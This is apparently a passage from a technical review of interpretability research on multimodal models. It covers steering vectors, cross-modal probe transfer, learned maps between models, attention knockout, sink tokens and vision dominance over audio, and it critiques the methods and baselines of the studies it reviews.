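Researchers often steer at the layer where a probe is most accurate. Wang and colleagues tested this choice by computing a direction for joy at each layer, the average activation for joy minus the average for neutral samples, with the two largest directions of variation in the dataset removed. They added it to the activations while the model answered 30 neutral prompts:

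h′ = h + 0.12 |h| v

The vector v has length 1, so each added vector is 12 per cent as long as the activation. A separate classifier estimated the probability that each reply expressed joy, and the table shows the average change in that probability.

| Layers steered | Change | 95 per cent interval | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 | +0.549 | 0.393 to 0.693 | −0.098 |
| 18 | +0.152 | −0.004 to 0.313 | −0.067 |
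| 27 | +0.021 | −0.078 to 0.128 | +0.019 |

Probes transferred best to text at layer 27, where steering had no detectable effect. Wang and colleagues describe a 26-fold gap between reading and steering, but they got that figure by comparing four layers with one. The gap between single layers is about sevenfold, and even this ratio is unstable because the effect at layer 27 could be zero.

A sweep over all 28 layers gives better evidence. Steering worked best at layer 18 for joy (+0.194), layer 17 for anger (+0.079) and layer 20 for sadness (+0.040), and had almost no effect in the first six layers or the last three. The weak effect at the last layer (layer 27, counting from zero) is unsurprising, because no later layer can build on a change made there. The probe at that layer also averages over all tokens, although the model uses the last-layer state only at positions where it predicts a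 word.

The best layers for reading and steering were 7 apart in Qwen2.5-Omni, 10 apart in Phi-4-Multimodal and 9 apart in MiniCPM-o-4.5. In MiniCPM-o, the best layer for reading (10) came before the best layer for steering (19), the reverse of the other two models. The team had set two criteria in advance and counted either as sufficient. All three models met the first, which was based on the distance between the best layers. None met the second, which required a correlation below 0.30 between reading and steering across layers; the correlations were 0.36 to 0.55. Probe accuracy is therefore a moderate guide to where steering works but a poor way to pick the single best layer. MiniCPM-o adds little to this conclusion, because steering four of its layers at once had no clear effect (+0.022).

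The measured size of the effect also depends on the judge. With 150 prompts and GPT-5.5 as the judge, steering four layers of Qwen2.5-Omni raised the joy score by 0.246, but the sadness and anger scores by only about 0.02 each. Since the team computed the directions from the three-modality dataset, the experiment doesn't show whether a direction found only in images can steer text.

### Photographs and written words in vision encoders

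Transfer can also be tested inside an image encoder if the text is a picture of a word. Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, used photographs of 143 kinds of object and images of the objects' names in various fonts. At each layer they trained a probe on one kind of image, tested it on the other, and averaged the two directions. They report

(accuracy − chance) / (100 − chance)

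so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

They compared three encoders, CLIP, DINO and MAE, each with about a billion parameters. In CLIP, probes began to recognise photographs about 40 per cent of the way through the network and words about 60 per cent of the way through, but transfer between the two rose only in the last tenth. In DINO and MAE, which learn without captions, probes also recognised both photographs and words, but transfer stayed near chance at every layer. The results were similar with 1,000 ImageNet classes.

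Karki and colleagues compared each photograph with the right word and with a similar-looking one, such as "horse" and "house", to check that CLIP wasn't just matching spellings. In early and middle layers, the photograph was about equally similar to both. In CLIP's deepest layers it was more similar to the right word, but in DINO and MAE it was not. CLIP also matched pictures of fruit to descriptions of their number and size above chance, though with low accuracy, and did worst on descriptions of relative position.

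Captions are not strictly necessary for transfer. A DINO model with 7 billion parameters, trained without them, showed clear transfer in its deep layers. It had trained on 8 billion images, while the smaller models had trained on 2 billion, so the transfer could come from its size, the extra data or both. Increasing the size from 300 million to 2 billion parameters on the same data had little effect on transfer.

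The near-chance results for the smaller DINO and MAE models are harder to interpret than CLIP's success. Photographs and printed words look very different, so there may be a large offset between their activations. This could make the probe fail even if the objects have similar directions in both. Direct matching by cosine similarity was also near chance, but an offset can disturb this too, by making the same few words the closest matches for every photograph. Centring the activations for photographs and printed words separately would help to distinguish an offset from the lack of a shared direction.

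### Steering vectors that work in text and images

A difference between averages avoids the offset problem. If every image activation contains the same offset c, then

(happy average + c) − (sad average + c) = happy average − sad average

In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) computed such differences in UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid, three models that generate text and images with the same weights. For each of eight concepts, they used 100 pairs of sentences, such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", and 100 pairs of edited photographs. They took the representation of each sentence's last token and the mean representation of each image's tokens, then added the resulting vector to the representations of the tokens the model generated in either modality.

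Gemini 3.7 Flash compared each steered output with an unsteered one and judged which showed more of the concept. The team repeated this at a range of steering strengths and summarised the results as the area under the curve. Recovery is the area for the transferred vector divided by the area for a vector from the same modality as the output, so a recovery of 1 means the transferred vector works as well as the same-modality one. The table gives averages over the three models.

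| Concept | Image vector on text | Text vector on images |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Colour | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Near or far | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Chaos | 0.70 | 1.06 |
| Cleanness | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Age | 0.60 | 1.45 |
| Size | 0.32 | 1.12 |
| Left or right | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Mean | 0.68 | 1.04 |

Recovery above 1 mostly reflects a weak baseline. In the middle layers, image vectors steered images with an area of 0.83 in UniAR but only 0.44 in Emu3.5 and 0.43 in Liquid, so a text vector could exceed them more easily in those two models. UniAR's results are the easiest to interpret, with a recovery of 0.84 on images and 0.74 on text in those layers. Recovery also doesn't compare vectors at equal strength. In Emu3.5, the team tested image vectors on images at strengths up to 1.5 and text vectors at up to 5.

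Vectors for left and right almost completely failed to transfer between modalities, but they barely worked within the same modality either, so this is little evidence about transfer. The method is poorly suited to position because averaging over an image's tokens discards most of the layout, and adding one vector to every token doesn't directly specify where the object should go. Size is a clearer failure of transfer, because text vectors for size steered text but image vectors rarely did. A vector for camera height steered images but had no visible effect on freely written text.

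Some vectors for concepts specific to one modality had related effects in the other. In images, a vector for formal language put people in suits, and one for French instead of English produced mansard roofs and invented French-looking words. A vector for low image resolution made text shorter and less detailed. These effects suggest that the vectors carry associations as well as the concept itself, such as formal clothing with formal language.

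The directions match only partly. In UniAR's middle layers, the happy-sad vectors from text and images had a cosine similarity of 0.47, compared with at most about 0.03 for random directions. But the average happy image was 53 times closer to the average sad image than to the average happy sentence. As in the two-dimensional example, the offset between modalities is large and the directions are similar.

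Some vectors transferred with almost no such similarity. For emotion in Emu3.5's middle layers, the cosine was 0.09, yet the text vector had a recovery of 1.18 on images. At strength 5, the text vector would move an activation only 0.45 along the image vector, less than a third as far as the image vector moves it at its own maximum. The text vector probably works partly through other directions, although noise in Emu3.5's image vectors for emotion also lowers the cosine. Successful steering shows that a vector found in text can make an image happier, but not that it does so through the direction that distinguishes happy images from sad ones.

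### Trained maps between separate models

To compare directions in separately trained models, researchers first have to train a map between them. Simple maps can work well. Merullo and colleagues trained a single linear map from a frozen image encoder to a frozen text-only language model, which then produced meaningful captions. *Are All Models Multimodal?* (Kielian, Dodhia and colleagues, 2026) did the same for speech, connecting Whisper-Small's speech encoder to Gemma-3-4B through one linear layer with normalisation before and after it. After training on 960 hours of recordings, the combination had a word error rate of 2.98 per cent, compared with 4.05 per cent for Whisper's own decoder.

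The next experiment by Kielian and colleagues suggests that the two models did not already represent speech and text alike. They tried to pass the speech vectors to a second language model through another linear map. When they fitted this map to the speech vectors, the best pair of models had a word error rate of 3.22 per cent. When they fitted it to vocabulary or text instead, all 628,167 transcripts had error rates of at least 50 per cent. Maps fitted to one speech encoder's vectors failed completely on another's in 14 of 16 tests, but one map fitted to both worked for both. A map's success on the kind of input it was fitted to therefore does not show that two spaces match in general.

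The more a method fits to the target modality, the less we can infer from its success about what the models had in common beforehand. The table shows how much each method fits when activations in both spaces have 3,584 dimensions.

| Method | Numbers fitted to the target modality | Needs matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged probe | 0 | No |
| Centring | 3,584 | No |
| Centring and whitening | About 6.4 million | No |
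| Rotation | About 6.4 million | Yes |
| Linear map | About 12.8 million | Yes |

Matched pairs matter as much as the number of weights in a learned map, because they specify which sound or picture belongs with which word. A probe applied unchanged to a second modality uses no such pairs, so its success is stronger evidence that the model already links the two modalities. If it fails, an offset or a difference in scale between the spaces may be the cause, so the failure is weaker evidence against shared structure. A learned map can correct for both, so its failure on new concepts despite ample training data is a better reason to doubt that the spaces share structure.

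Ngo and Kim (2024), in *What Do Language Models Hear?*, tested learned maps on new concepts. They asked whether language models trained only on text represent how things sound. For each of 100 kinds of sound, they took a language model's vector t for the name in a phrase such as "the sound of harmonica", and vectors a for recordings from an audio model. They trained two linear maps to maximise

cos(W₁t, W₂a)

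for matching pairs relative to mismatched ones. This is a contrastive probe. It trained on 70 kinds of sound and then had to match recordings of the other 30 to names from a list of 144. A match counted if the right name was among the top three, which happens by chance 2.08 per cent of the time.

The best combination, GPT-2 XL with the audio model PaSST, scored 25 per cent. Shuffling the text vectors reduced this to 2 per cent, and a randomly initialised language model gave 1 per cent. The training scores, above 97 per cent for most sounds, are much less informative, because GPT-2 XL's vectors have 1,600 numbers each and a linear map can usually send 70 such vectors anywhere. Only the scores on held-out sounds test whether the arrangement of the text vectors matches the audio.

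The match is mostly coarse. With GPT-2 XL, the probe ranked the right name first for only 4 per cent of held-out recordings. Its best results included female speech, which is close to male speech in both spaces, so the probe could find the right region from a sound it had trained on. GloVe, a much simpler method that gives each word one fixed vector, scored up to 21 per cent with PaSST, which suggests that much of the structure comes from which words occur together. A map restricted to rotation averaged 17 per cent across language models with PaSST, against 20 per cent for the contrastive probe, so most of the result doesn't depend on the contrastive probe's extra flexibility. However, PaSST was trained on human labels for sounds, which may have made its categories more like those in language. AudioMAE, trained without labels, reached at most 10 per cent.

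Learned maps are more useful for comparing two models when both get the same kind of map. Singh, He and Linzen (2026) used them in *A Failure of Imagination* to test whether training on images makes a language model's representations of text more visual. They compared Qwen2.5 with Qwen2.5-VL, and Mistral Nemo with Pixtral, the vision-language model built on it. The models were given code that draws rectangles and trapeziums, with the lines in random order, and had to count each shape. The vision-language models did well when shown the finished picture, but from the code alone they did about as badly as the text-only versions.

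Linear probes for the number of each shape gave similar scores before and after vision training. So did contrastive probes that matched the language model's activations on the code to DINOv2's vectors for the picture. All of them beat probes on a randomly initialised language model, so the text-only models already had some structure in common with the pictures, and vision training added little. The contrastive result was the same with SigLIP as the image encoder and with ordinary photographs and captions. The probes were equally flexible for both versions of each model, so probe flexibility can't easily explain the lack of a difference.

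Singh and colleagues then trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL to produce, from the code, the hidden states it had produced from the picture. The training included no counts or mention of counting. Counting accuracy on the code still improved substantially, even on drawings with up to eight shapes when the training examples had at most four. The gains were modest when the prompt included worked examples. The model could therefore learn to represent this kind of text more visually, but its original vision training had not taught it to.

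## Conflicting inputs and blocked pathways

A model may represent barking similarly in pictures, sound and text but still rely on only one of them when it receives all three. Ordinary clips rarely reveal which one it used, because the picture and sound usually match. If the model's caption for a clip of a barking dog mentions barking, the word could come from the soundtrack or the picture.

Removing one modality is not a conclusive test, because the model can infer the missing content from the other. In *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others*, Chen, Chakka and colleagues (2025) replaced soundtracks with silence and asked models which sound each clip contained. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B still named the original sound for 46.6 per cent of the clips and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite for 59.2 per cent, presumably by inferring it from the picture.

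When a clip's picture and sound conflict, a model's answers can show which of the two it used. Chen and colleagues' benchmark, MMA-Bench, has 658 clips with their own soundtracks and 658 with a soundtrack from another clip, so a church bell may appear on screen while a dog barks. Each clip has one question about the picture and one about the sound. On the swapped clips, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and PandaGPT identified the sound only 1 to 4 per cent of the time, which is close to guessing, but they answered questions about the picture about as accurately as on the original clips. Qwen2.5-Omni and VideoLLaMA2 lost accuracy on both questions, so a misleading sound also affected their answers about the picture.

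The conflict between inputs has to be strong enough to mislead a model. Selvakumar and colleagues checked AVHBench, an older benchmark with pictures meant to mislead models about sound. The pictures had little of the intended effect, as accuracy was 75.6 per cent with them and 73.0 per cent without them.

### Swapped soundtracks

Selvakumar and colleagues therefore looked for soundtracks that nobody could guess from the picture. They started with AudioCaps, a set of YouTube clips with human-written descriptions of the sounds. They compared every sound description with every picture description, then paired clips so that the total similarity was as low as possible. In one of the resulting clips, a bird sits on a wire while a man talks over running water. The test set has the 250 least similar pairs and 250 unchanged clips.

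Each model had to "describe what you see and hear". A language model compared the captions with the reference descriptions and scored picture and sound separately from 0 to 1. Its scores for sound had a rank correlation of 0.82 with human ratings. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 60 per cent for sound on the unchanged clips and 23 per cent on the swapped ones.

The team applied the logit lens to the audio tokens to check whether the sound was missing from the model's internal states. The judge then scored how well the resulting words covered the sounds in the reference description. The table gives the results for swapped clips as percentages.

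| Model | Words read from audio tokens | Caption |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 61.4 | 23 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 75.4 | 22.1 |
| VideoLLaMA 2.1 | 59.9 | 34.1 |

The two columns measure different things. The score for the audio tokens is a recall score, so a list containing "siren" gets credit whatever else is on it. The caption score also penalises invented sounds. In an example the team gave the judge, a caption that named one of three sounds and invented three others scored 0.25. The lens returns a word for every audio token at every layer, and some of these could match the description by chance. Scoring the same words against another clip's description would show how often that happens.

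The 38-point difference for Qwen2.5-Omni therefore overstates how much audio information the captions leave out. In some clips, though, the lens returned the right sound and the caption omitted it entirely, which is harder to attribute to the scoring. But most of the readable words appeared in the last five layers, and audio tokens in Qwen3-Omni's late layers no longer affected the answer. So the words show that the model had encoded the sound, but not that the caption could have used it at that point.

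### How attention knockout works

In an attention knockout, the researcher chooses source tokens S, such as the video tokens, and target tokens T, such as the words of the caption, and changes the attention mask at selected layers so that

M(i, j) = −∞ for every i in T and j in S

As with the causal mask, these entries become weights of zero, so the targets can't read the sources directly. The researcher then measures how much the model's output changes. For a multiple-choice question, the measure can be the relative change in the probability of the model's answer:

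Δp = (p(blocked) − p(normal)) / p(normal)

Blocking a pathway at a single layer usually has little effect, because the targets can get the same information one layer earlier or later. Researchers therefore block seven or nine consecutive layers at a time and move this window through the network. Even then, a target keeps any information it received in layers before the window. Information can also reach the target indirectly. If the question tokens already contain information from the video, the caption can still get it from them.

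Attention weights add up to 1, so blocking some tokens increases the weight on the rest. Suppose a caption token gives a weight of 0.1 to the audio, 0.3 to the video and 0.6 to the text. With the video blocked, the audio gets 0.1 / 0.7 = 0.14 and the text gets 0.86. An effect of blocking the video can therefore come from losing the video or from the extra weight on the audio and text.

Blocking attention to some tokens can push the model into states that never occurred in training. For example, attention heads, the units that compute attention in parallel within a layer, often put their weight on sink tokens when nothing relevant is available. If the sinks are among the blocked tokens, that weight has to go to tokens the head would normally ignore. A drop in accuracy may then reflect general damage rather than the loss of specific information. Extreme inputs cause the same problem even when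 no tokens are blocked. When Chen and colleagues replaced all the frames with black ones, PandaGPT stopped producing coherent answers to questions about the picture. Blocking an equal number of random tokens helps to distinguish the two explanations, as does checking that the model can still perform an unrelated task.

### Blocking sight and sound in captions

Selvakumar and colleagues blocked the caption's tokens from attending to audio or video in windows of nine layers. They used separate prompts for this test, "describe what you see" and "describe what you hear". The table gives approximate values for the largest effects on Qwen2.5-Omni's captions.

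| Clips | Description of | Audio blocked | Video blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Picture | No clear change | 10% drop |
| Unchanged | Sound | 10% drop | 10% drop |
| Swapped | Picture | No clear change | 40% drop |
| Swapped | Sound | 50% drop | 50% recovery |

On the unchanged clips, blocking the audio barely affected descriptions of sound, because the model could infer the sound from the picture. Only the swapped clips show that the model uses the audio. Blocking had the largest effects in the last layers. When Selvakumar and colleagues blocked the video there, scores for descriptions of sound rose close to those on unchanged clips. They conclude that visual information suppresses audio in these layers.

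Damage is unlikely to explain an improvement, but the scoring may explain part of it. If a caption mentions both the siren and a bark that isn't there, dropping the bark raises its score even though the model has recovered no more sound. A recall score for the captions would distinguish removing false sounds from recovering real ones. The extra attention weight is a less likely explanation if it has to reach the audio tokens directly, because the caption's attention to audio was already close to zero after the first few layers.

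VideoLLaMA 2.1 also described sound much better with the video blocked. MiniCPM-o 2.6 improved less, but it improved even on unchanged clips.

### The route to a multiple-choice answer

Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues (2026), in *From Senses to Decisions*, dispute that integration happens in the last layers. They used Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, which was also the main model in the captioning study, but gave it multiple-choice questions about people speaking. The questions combine the senses, for example asking what a man says just before he puts on a red jacket. They applied knockout in seven-layer windows to questions the model had answered correctly.

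Information from audio and video reached the answer in stages. Video frames exchanged information with one another in the early and middle layers. Audio and video also exchanged information in these layers on tasks that required matching them closely. Information from both modalities then passed to the question tokens in the middle layers, and from there to the last token, which produces the answer, in the late layers. Blocking the last token from attending directly to audio or video had almost no effect. According to the team, studies of image models, including *Cross-Modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, found the same route.

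The last token's attention to video nevertheless jumps at layer 31, counting from 0 to 35. Most of this attention goes to a few sink tokens with very long vectors, usually at the start of a frame. When the team stopped all text tokens from reading audio or video from layer 31 onwards, accuracy went from 42.24 to 42.52 per cent. Removing the video, audio and most question tokens from the sequence after layers 26 to 29 changed accuracy by less than one point on four types of question. High attention to video in late layers is therefore weak evidence that a model uses it. The same caution applies to *AccKV*'s finding that attention shifts towards video in higher layers whatever the task.

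Suharitdamrong and colleagues suggest that the late integration seen in captioning may also reflect sinks. This could explain the attention pattern, but it doesn't easily explain why blocking those layers changed the captions' scores by up to half. The disagreement more likely comes from the difference in tasks. A caption may need new details from the clip at every word, while the question tokens can collect the few facts needed for a one-letter answer. Transcription and question answering differ in a similar way in audio models. Blocking only the sink tokens during captioning would test the sink explanation.

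The route also depends on how the input is arranged. When the team gave Qwen2.5-Omni several separate images and recordings, the information took two parallel paths, one through the last item in the prompt and the other through the letters of the answer options.

### Tokens that store the other modality

Audio and video tokens can also store information from each other. *Probing Cross-modal Information Hubs in Audio-Visual LLMs* (Jung, Jung and colleagues, 2026) looks for this information with causal tracing, which copies activations from one run into another. It uses clips where one modality determined the answer. For example, a model might identify a game as squash from the sound alone or from the sound and picture together, but as tennis from the picture alone.

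The test has three steps. The model first processes the whole clip and answers "squash". The researchers then blank out the sound, and it answers "tennis". Finally, they run the clip without sound again but copy in the activations of some video tokens from the first run. If the answer moves back towards "squash", those video tokens must have taken up information from the sound. The measure is

effect = P(squash, with copied activations) − P(squash, sound blanked out)

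Jung and colleagues compared tokens covering the visible object, sink tokens, and random sets of tokens the same size as the sink sets. In five models from the Qwen2.5-Omni and video-SALMONN families, copying the sink tokens had the largest effect. The reverse test, for visual information in audio tokens, showed the same pattern, though more weakly in the video-SALMONN2+ models.

They then divided the sinks by which modality's tokens attended to them, using the average attention V from video tokens and A from audio tokens:

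score = (V − A) / (V + A)

A video sink with a low score receives most of its attention from audio tokens. The half of the sinks that received more attention from the other modality had nearly the same effect as all the sinks combined.

This seems to contradict evidence that sinks contain little about the input, but the studies use the term "sink" differently. *See What You Are Told* (2025) found that over 90 per cent of visual sinks were in the background of images, and the sinks in CLIP's encoder were nearly identical across images. Jung and colleagues ranked tokens by how often they behaved as sinks across layers, then selected a number equal to between a quarter and a half of the sequence length. Such a large group will include many tokens that are not sinks at most layers. Their result is therefore better evidence that cross-modal information is unevenly spread than that extreme sinks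 store it.

Position could also matter, because the video tokens in the first chunk of Qwen2.5-Omni's interleaved input come before any sound and so can't contain audio information. Matching the random sets for position as well as number would rule out the possibility that the selected tokens just come later in the clip. The team also found that directing more attention to the cross-modal sinks reduced the number of invented objects in models' descriptions, which suggests that the information there is usable.

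### False details in the question

The user's words can also conflict with the clip. Nguyen and colleagues built IMAVB, a benchmark of 500 film clips lasting one to five minutes. Each clip has four questions, two about something visible and two about something audible. One question in each pair contains a false detail, such as the wrong shirt colour. Besides four ordinary answers, the model can choose "The visual detail in the question is incorrect" or the equivalent for audio.

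Seven of the eight open models rejected at most 16.2 per cent of the false visual details and at most 6.6 per cent of the false audio details. Qwen3-Omni rejected 72.8 per cent of the false visual details and 23.6 per cent of the false audio details, but it answered only 40.6 per cent of the accurate visual questions correctly, the lowest score of the eight. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the same trade-off, rejecting 94.0 per cent of the false visual details and 48.6 per cent of the false audio details.

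The researchers trained linear probes on the last token to detect whether a question contained a false detail. For visual details in Qwen2.5-Omni, the probe at the best layer was 86.0 per cent accurate, although the model itself rejected only 16.0 per cent of the false ones. The probe's test had twice as many accurate questions as misleading ones, so always answering "accurate" would score 66.7 per cent. It also included accurate questions about sound, which made the task easier. A fairer test used equal numbers of accurate and misleading questions about the same modality. The table gives its results in per cent, with the models' own rejection rates.

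| Model | Vision probe | After text removal | Rejected | Audio probe | After text removal | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLA | 82.8 | 79.0 | 6.8 | 69.6 | 67.7 | 0.0 |
| OmniVinci | 80.4 | 78.9 | 6.6 | 70.1 | 66.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 79.4 | 77.7 | 16.0 | 70.4 | 67.0 | 0.6 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 81.2 | 78.7 | 9.0 | 70.3 | 69.5 | 6.6 |
| Uni-MoE-2.0-Omni | 78.8 | 76.7 | 9.0 | 66.9 | 65.6 | 0.0 |
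| Video-SALMONN-2 | 82.5 | 80.7 | 16.2 | 66.7 | 65.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 83.4 | 79.8 | 72.8 | 66.9 | 65.0 | 23.6 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 13.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.6 |
| Word counts only | 73.4 | – | – | 71.4 | – | – |

On audio, every model except Baichuan was below the word-count baseline even before the text features were removed, so these probes provide no evidence that the models detected a conflict between the question and the sound. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the audio evidence is weaker and that several models fall below the baseline.

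On vision, the probes still score 3 to 7 points higher than the word-count classifier after text removal. But the removal may have left some cues from the wording. The researchers deleted the directions in the activations that predicted sentence embeddings, and a classifier using those embeddings scored only 66.8 per cent, less than the one using word counts. Running probes on the questions alone would show how much of the 77 to 81 per cent score depends on the film.

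There is still a gap between the probes' results and the models' answers. In one test, Qwen2.5-Omni was asked directly whether the visual description was accurate. It accepted 95.4 per cent of the accurate descriptions but rejected only 5.8 per cent of the false ones, for an average of 50.6 per cent, almost exactly chance. The probe scored 79.4 on the same distinction, but the source of its information is uncertain. If most of it comes from the question's wording, the model isn't failing to use visual information, and wording alone is no good reason to reject a question. Only the part of the probe's score above the text baseline could support the claim that models detect a visual conflict but don't use it in their answers.

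The probe on Baichuan scored about 99 per cent or more at layer 2. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to encoder outputs that are easy to separate, but the accurate and misleading questions come with the same clip, so the encoders' outputs should be identical. A model is also unlikely to be able to compare one detail with several minutes of film by its second layer. It seems more likely that the two sets of inputs were prepared or recorded differently, although the published results don't identify a difference. The researchers exclude Baichuan from some of their averages, and its scores should not count as evidence of grounding.

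### Feeding the probe's signal back

To test whether the signal could improve the answers, Nguyen and colleagues used a small nonlinear probe to adjust the scores of the two rejection options. Leaving out a correction for the model's preference between those options, the adjustment is

L′ = L + σ(γ(g − α)) · (sΔ + δ)

L is the score of a rejection option, g rises with the probe's confidence that the question is misleading, and Δ is the best ordinary answer's lead over the best rejection. The other symbols are settings the researchers tuned.

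Balanced accuracy, the average of the scores on accurate and misleading questions, rose from 38.0 to 53.0 per cent across the eight models. Correct rejections of misleading questions rose from about 11 to 54 per cent, while accuracy on the accurate questions fell from about 65 to 52 per cent.

This gain is less impressive than it seems. A rule that rejected every question, choosing the visual or audio option to match the question's subject, would score 0 on accurate questions and 100 on misleading ones, for a balanced accuracy of 50. The unadjusted models score below that because they almost never reject a question.

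A stricter version of the test, which allowed each model to lose at most 3 points on accurate questions, is more convincing. Balanced accuracy still rose by an average of 9.9 points, and correct rejections reached 29 per cent. Rejecting questions at random with the same loss would add only about 5 points to the rejection rate, so the adjustment must use a real difference between accurate and misleading questions. The result doesn't show that this difference comes from the clip, because the probe used the original activations, which include all the cues in the wording. Repeating the test with the text-reduced activations would address this.

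### Random baselines for attention heads

Some studies try to locate conflict processing in particular attention heads. *Prior Dominance in Audio-Visual LLMs* reports 21 "conflict-resolution" heads in layers 15 to 18 of VideoLLaMA 2, well before the model's answer stabilizes around layer 25. Interpreting a result like this requires knowing the effect of manipulating 21 other heads from the same layers.

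Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, show how misleading a poor comparison can be. They worked with images in Qwen3-VL-8B and selected 100 heads at a time by how strongly they attended to the relevant part of a picture. They varied the selection method to get 12 sets of heads, then tested each set by steering attention. In a grid of four photographs, they forced the heads to look at the photograph with the correct answer or at a wrong one:

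score = P(correct, heads on the right photograph) − P(correct, heads on a wrong one)

None of the 12 sets clearly beat random heads from the same layers. The scores of individual random sets ranged from −0.34 to 0.84, so a study with only one random set could make almost any selection look good or bad. If b of R random sets do at least as well as the selected heads, the p-value is

p = (b + 1) / (R + 1)

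With one random set, p can't fall below 0.5. With 20, it can reach 0.048.

In a different test, Kadir and Sonntag stopped each set of selected heads from attending to the image and measured how much this lowered the probability of the correct answer. Two of the sets had a larger effect than any of 250 random sets, by 17 to 19 standard deviations. A model can therefore depend on certain heads even if making them attend elsewhere changes its answers no more than doing the same to random heads.

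### How far vision dominates

The studies that swap soundtracks all found that a visible object can lead a model to report a sound that isn't there. Wen, Mo and colleagues found the same problem in leading closed models from Google and OpenAI (*When Vision Speaks for Sound*), so it isn't confined to small open models.

Selvakumar and colleagues suggest that models inherit this preference from their vision-language training. They gave Qwen2.5-VL, which can't process sound, the same picture as Qwen2.5-Omni and the words Qwen2.5-Omni had written so far. When Qwen2.5-Omni's next token described a sound, it was Qwen2.5-VL's first choice 66 per cent of the time and among its top three choices 85 per cent of the time. The comparison exaggerates the role of vision, though, because the sound in unchanged clips can often be guessed correctly from the picture, and "flying" is easy to guess after "the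 sound of a helicopter" without any picture. A language model given only the preceding words would be a useful baseline.

Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues (2026), in *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words*, measured how much video and audio tokens contributed to each word that nine models wrote. If the attention weights stay fixed, one can trace a word's score back through the network and divide it into parts:

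score = video + audio + prompt + earlier words + remainder

On ordinary clips, video contributed more than audio overall, but the balance depended on the word. In Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, audio contributed more than video in 5 per cent of cases for words naming a source, such as "baby", and in 19 per cent for words naming a sound, such as "crying". The corresponding figures were 16 and 40 per cent in Ola-7B, and both were zero in two video-SALMONN 2 models. These figures show which tokens the model took information from, not where that information originated, because a video token may contain information about an earlier sound.

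When video and audio conflicted, audio contributed more than video to words for the sound in most of the models. This doesn't contradict the captioning results, because the analysis covers only words that a model wrote and leaves out sounds it never mentioned, such as a siren.

The IMAVB results are less consistent. With the answer options in a fixed order, every model rejected false audio details less often than false visual ones. But when the researchers shuffled the options, Video-SALMONN-2 rejected more of the false audio details (15.9 per cent, against 11.1 per cent of the visual ones), and Baichuan rejected 9.3 per cent of each. The audio descriptions were more abstract, such as naming a style of music, which may have made them harder to check.

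Sound can also interfere with vision. Removing the soundtrack improved detection of false visual details by 5 to 6 points in Qwen2.5-Omni, Video-SALMONN-2 and Baichuan. Removing the video raised Qwen3-Omni's rejection of false audio details by 14.4 points but changed the scores of most other models by no more than one point. Removing either input hurt MiniCPM-o 2.6, which lost 4.4 points on visual details without the sound and 5.8 points on audio details without the video.
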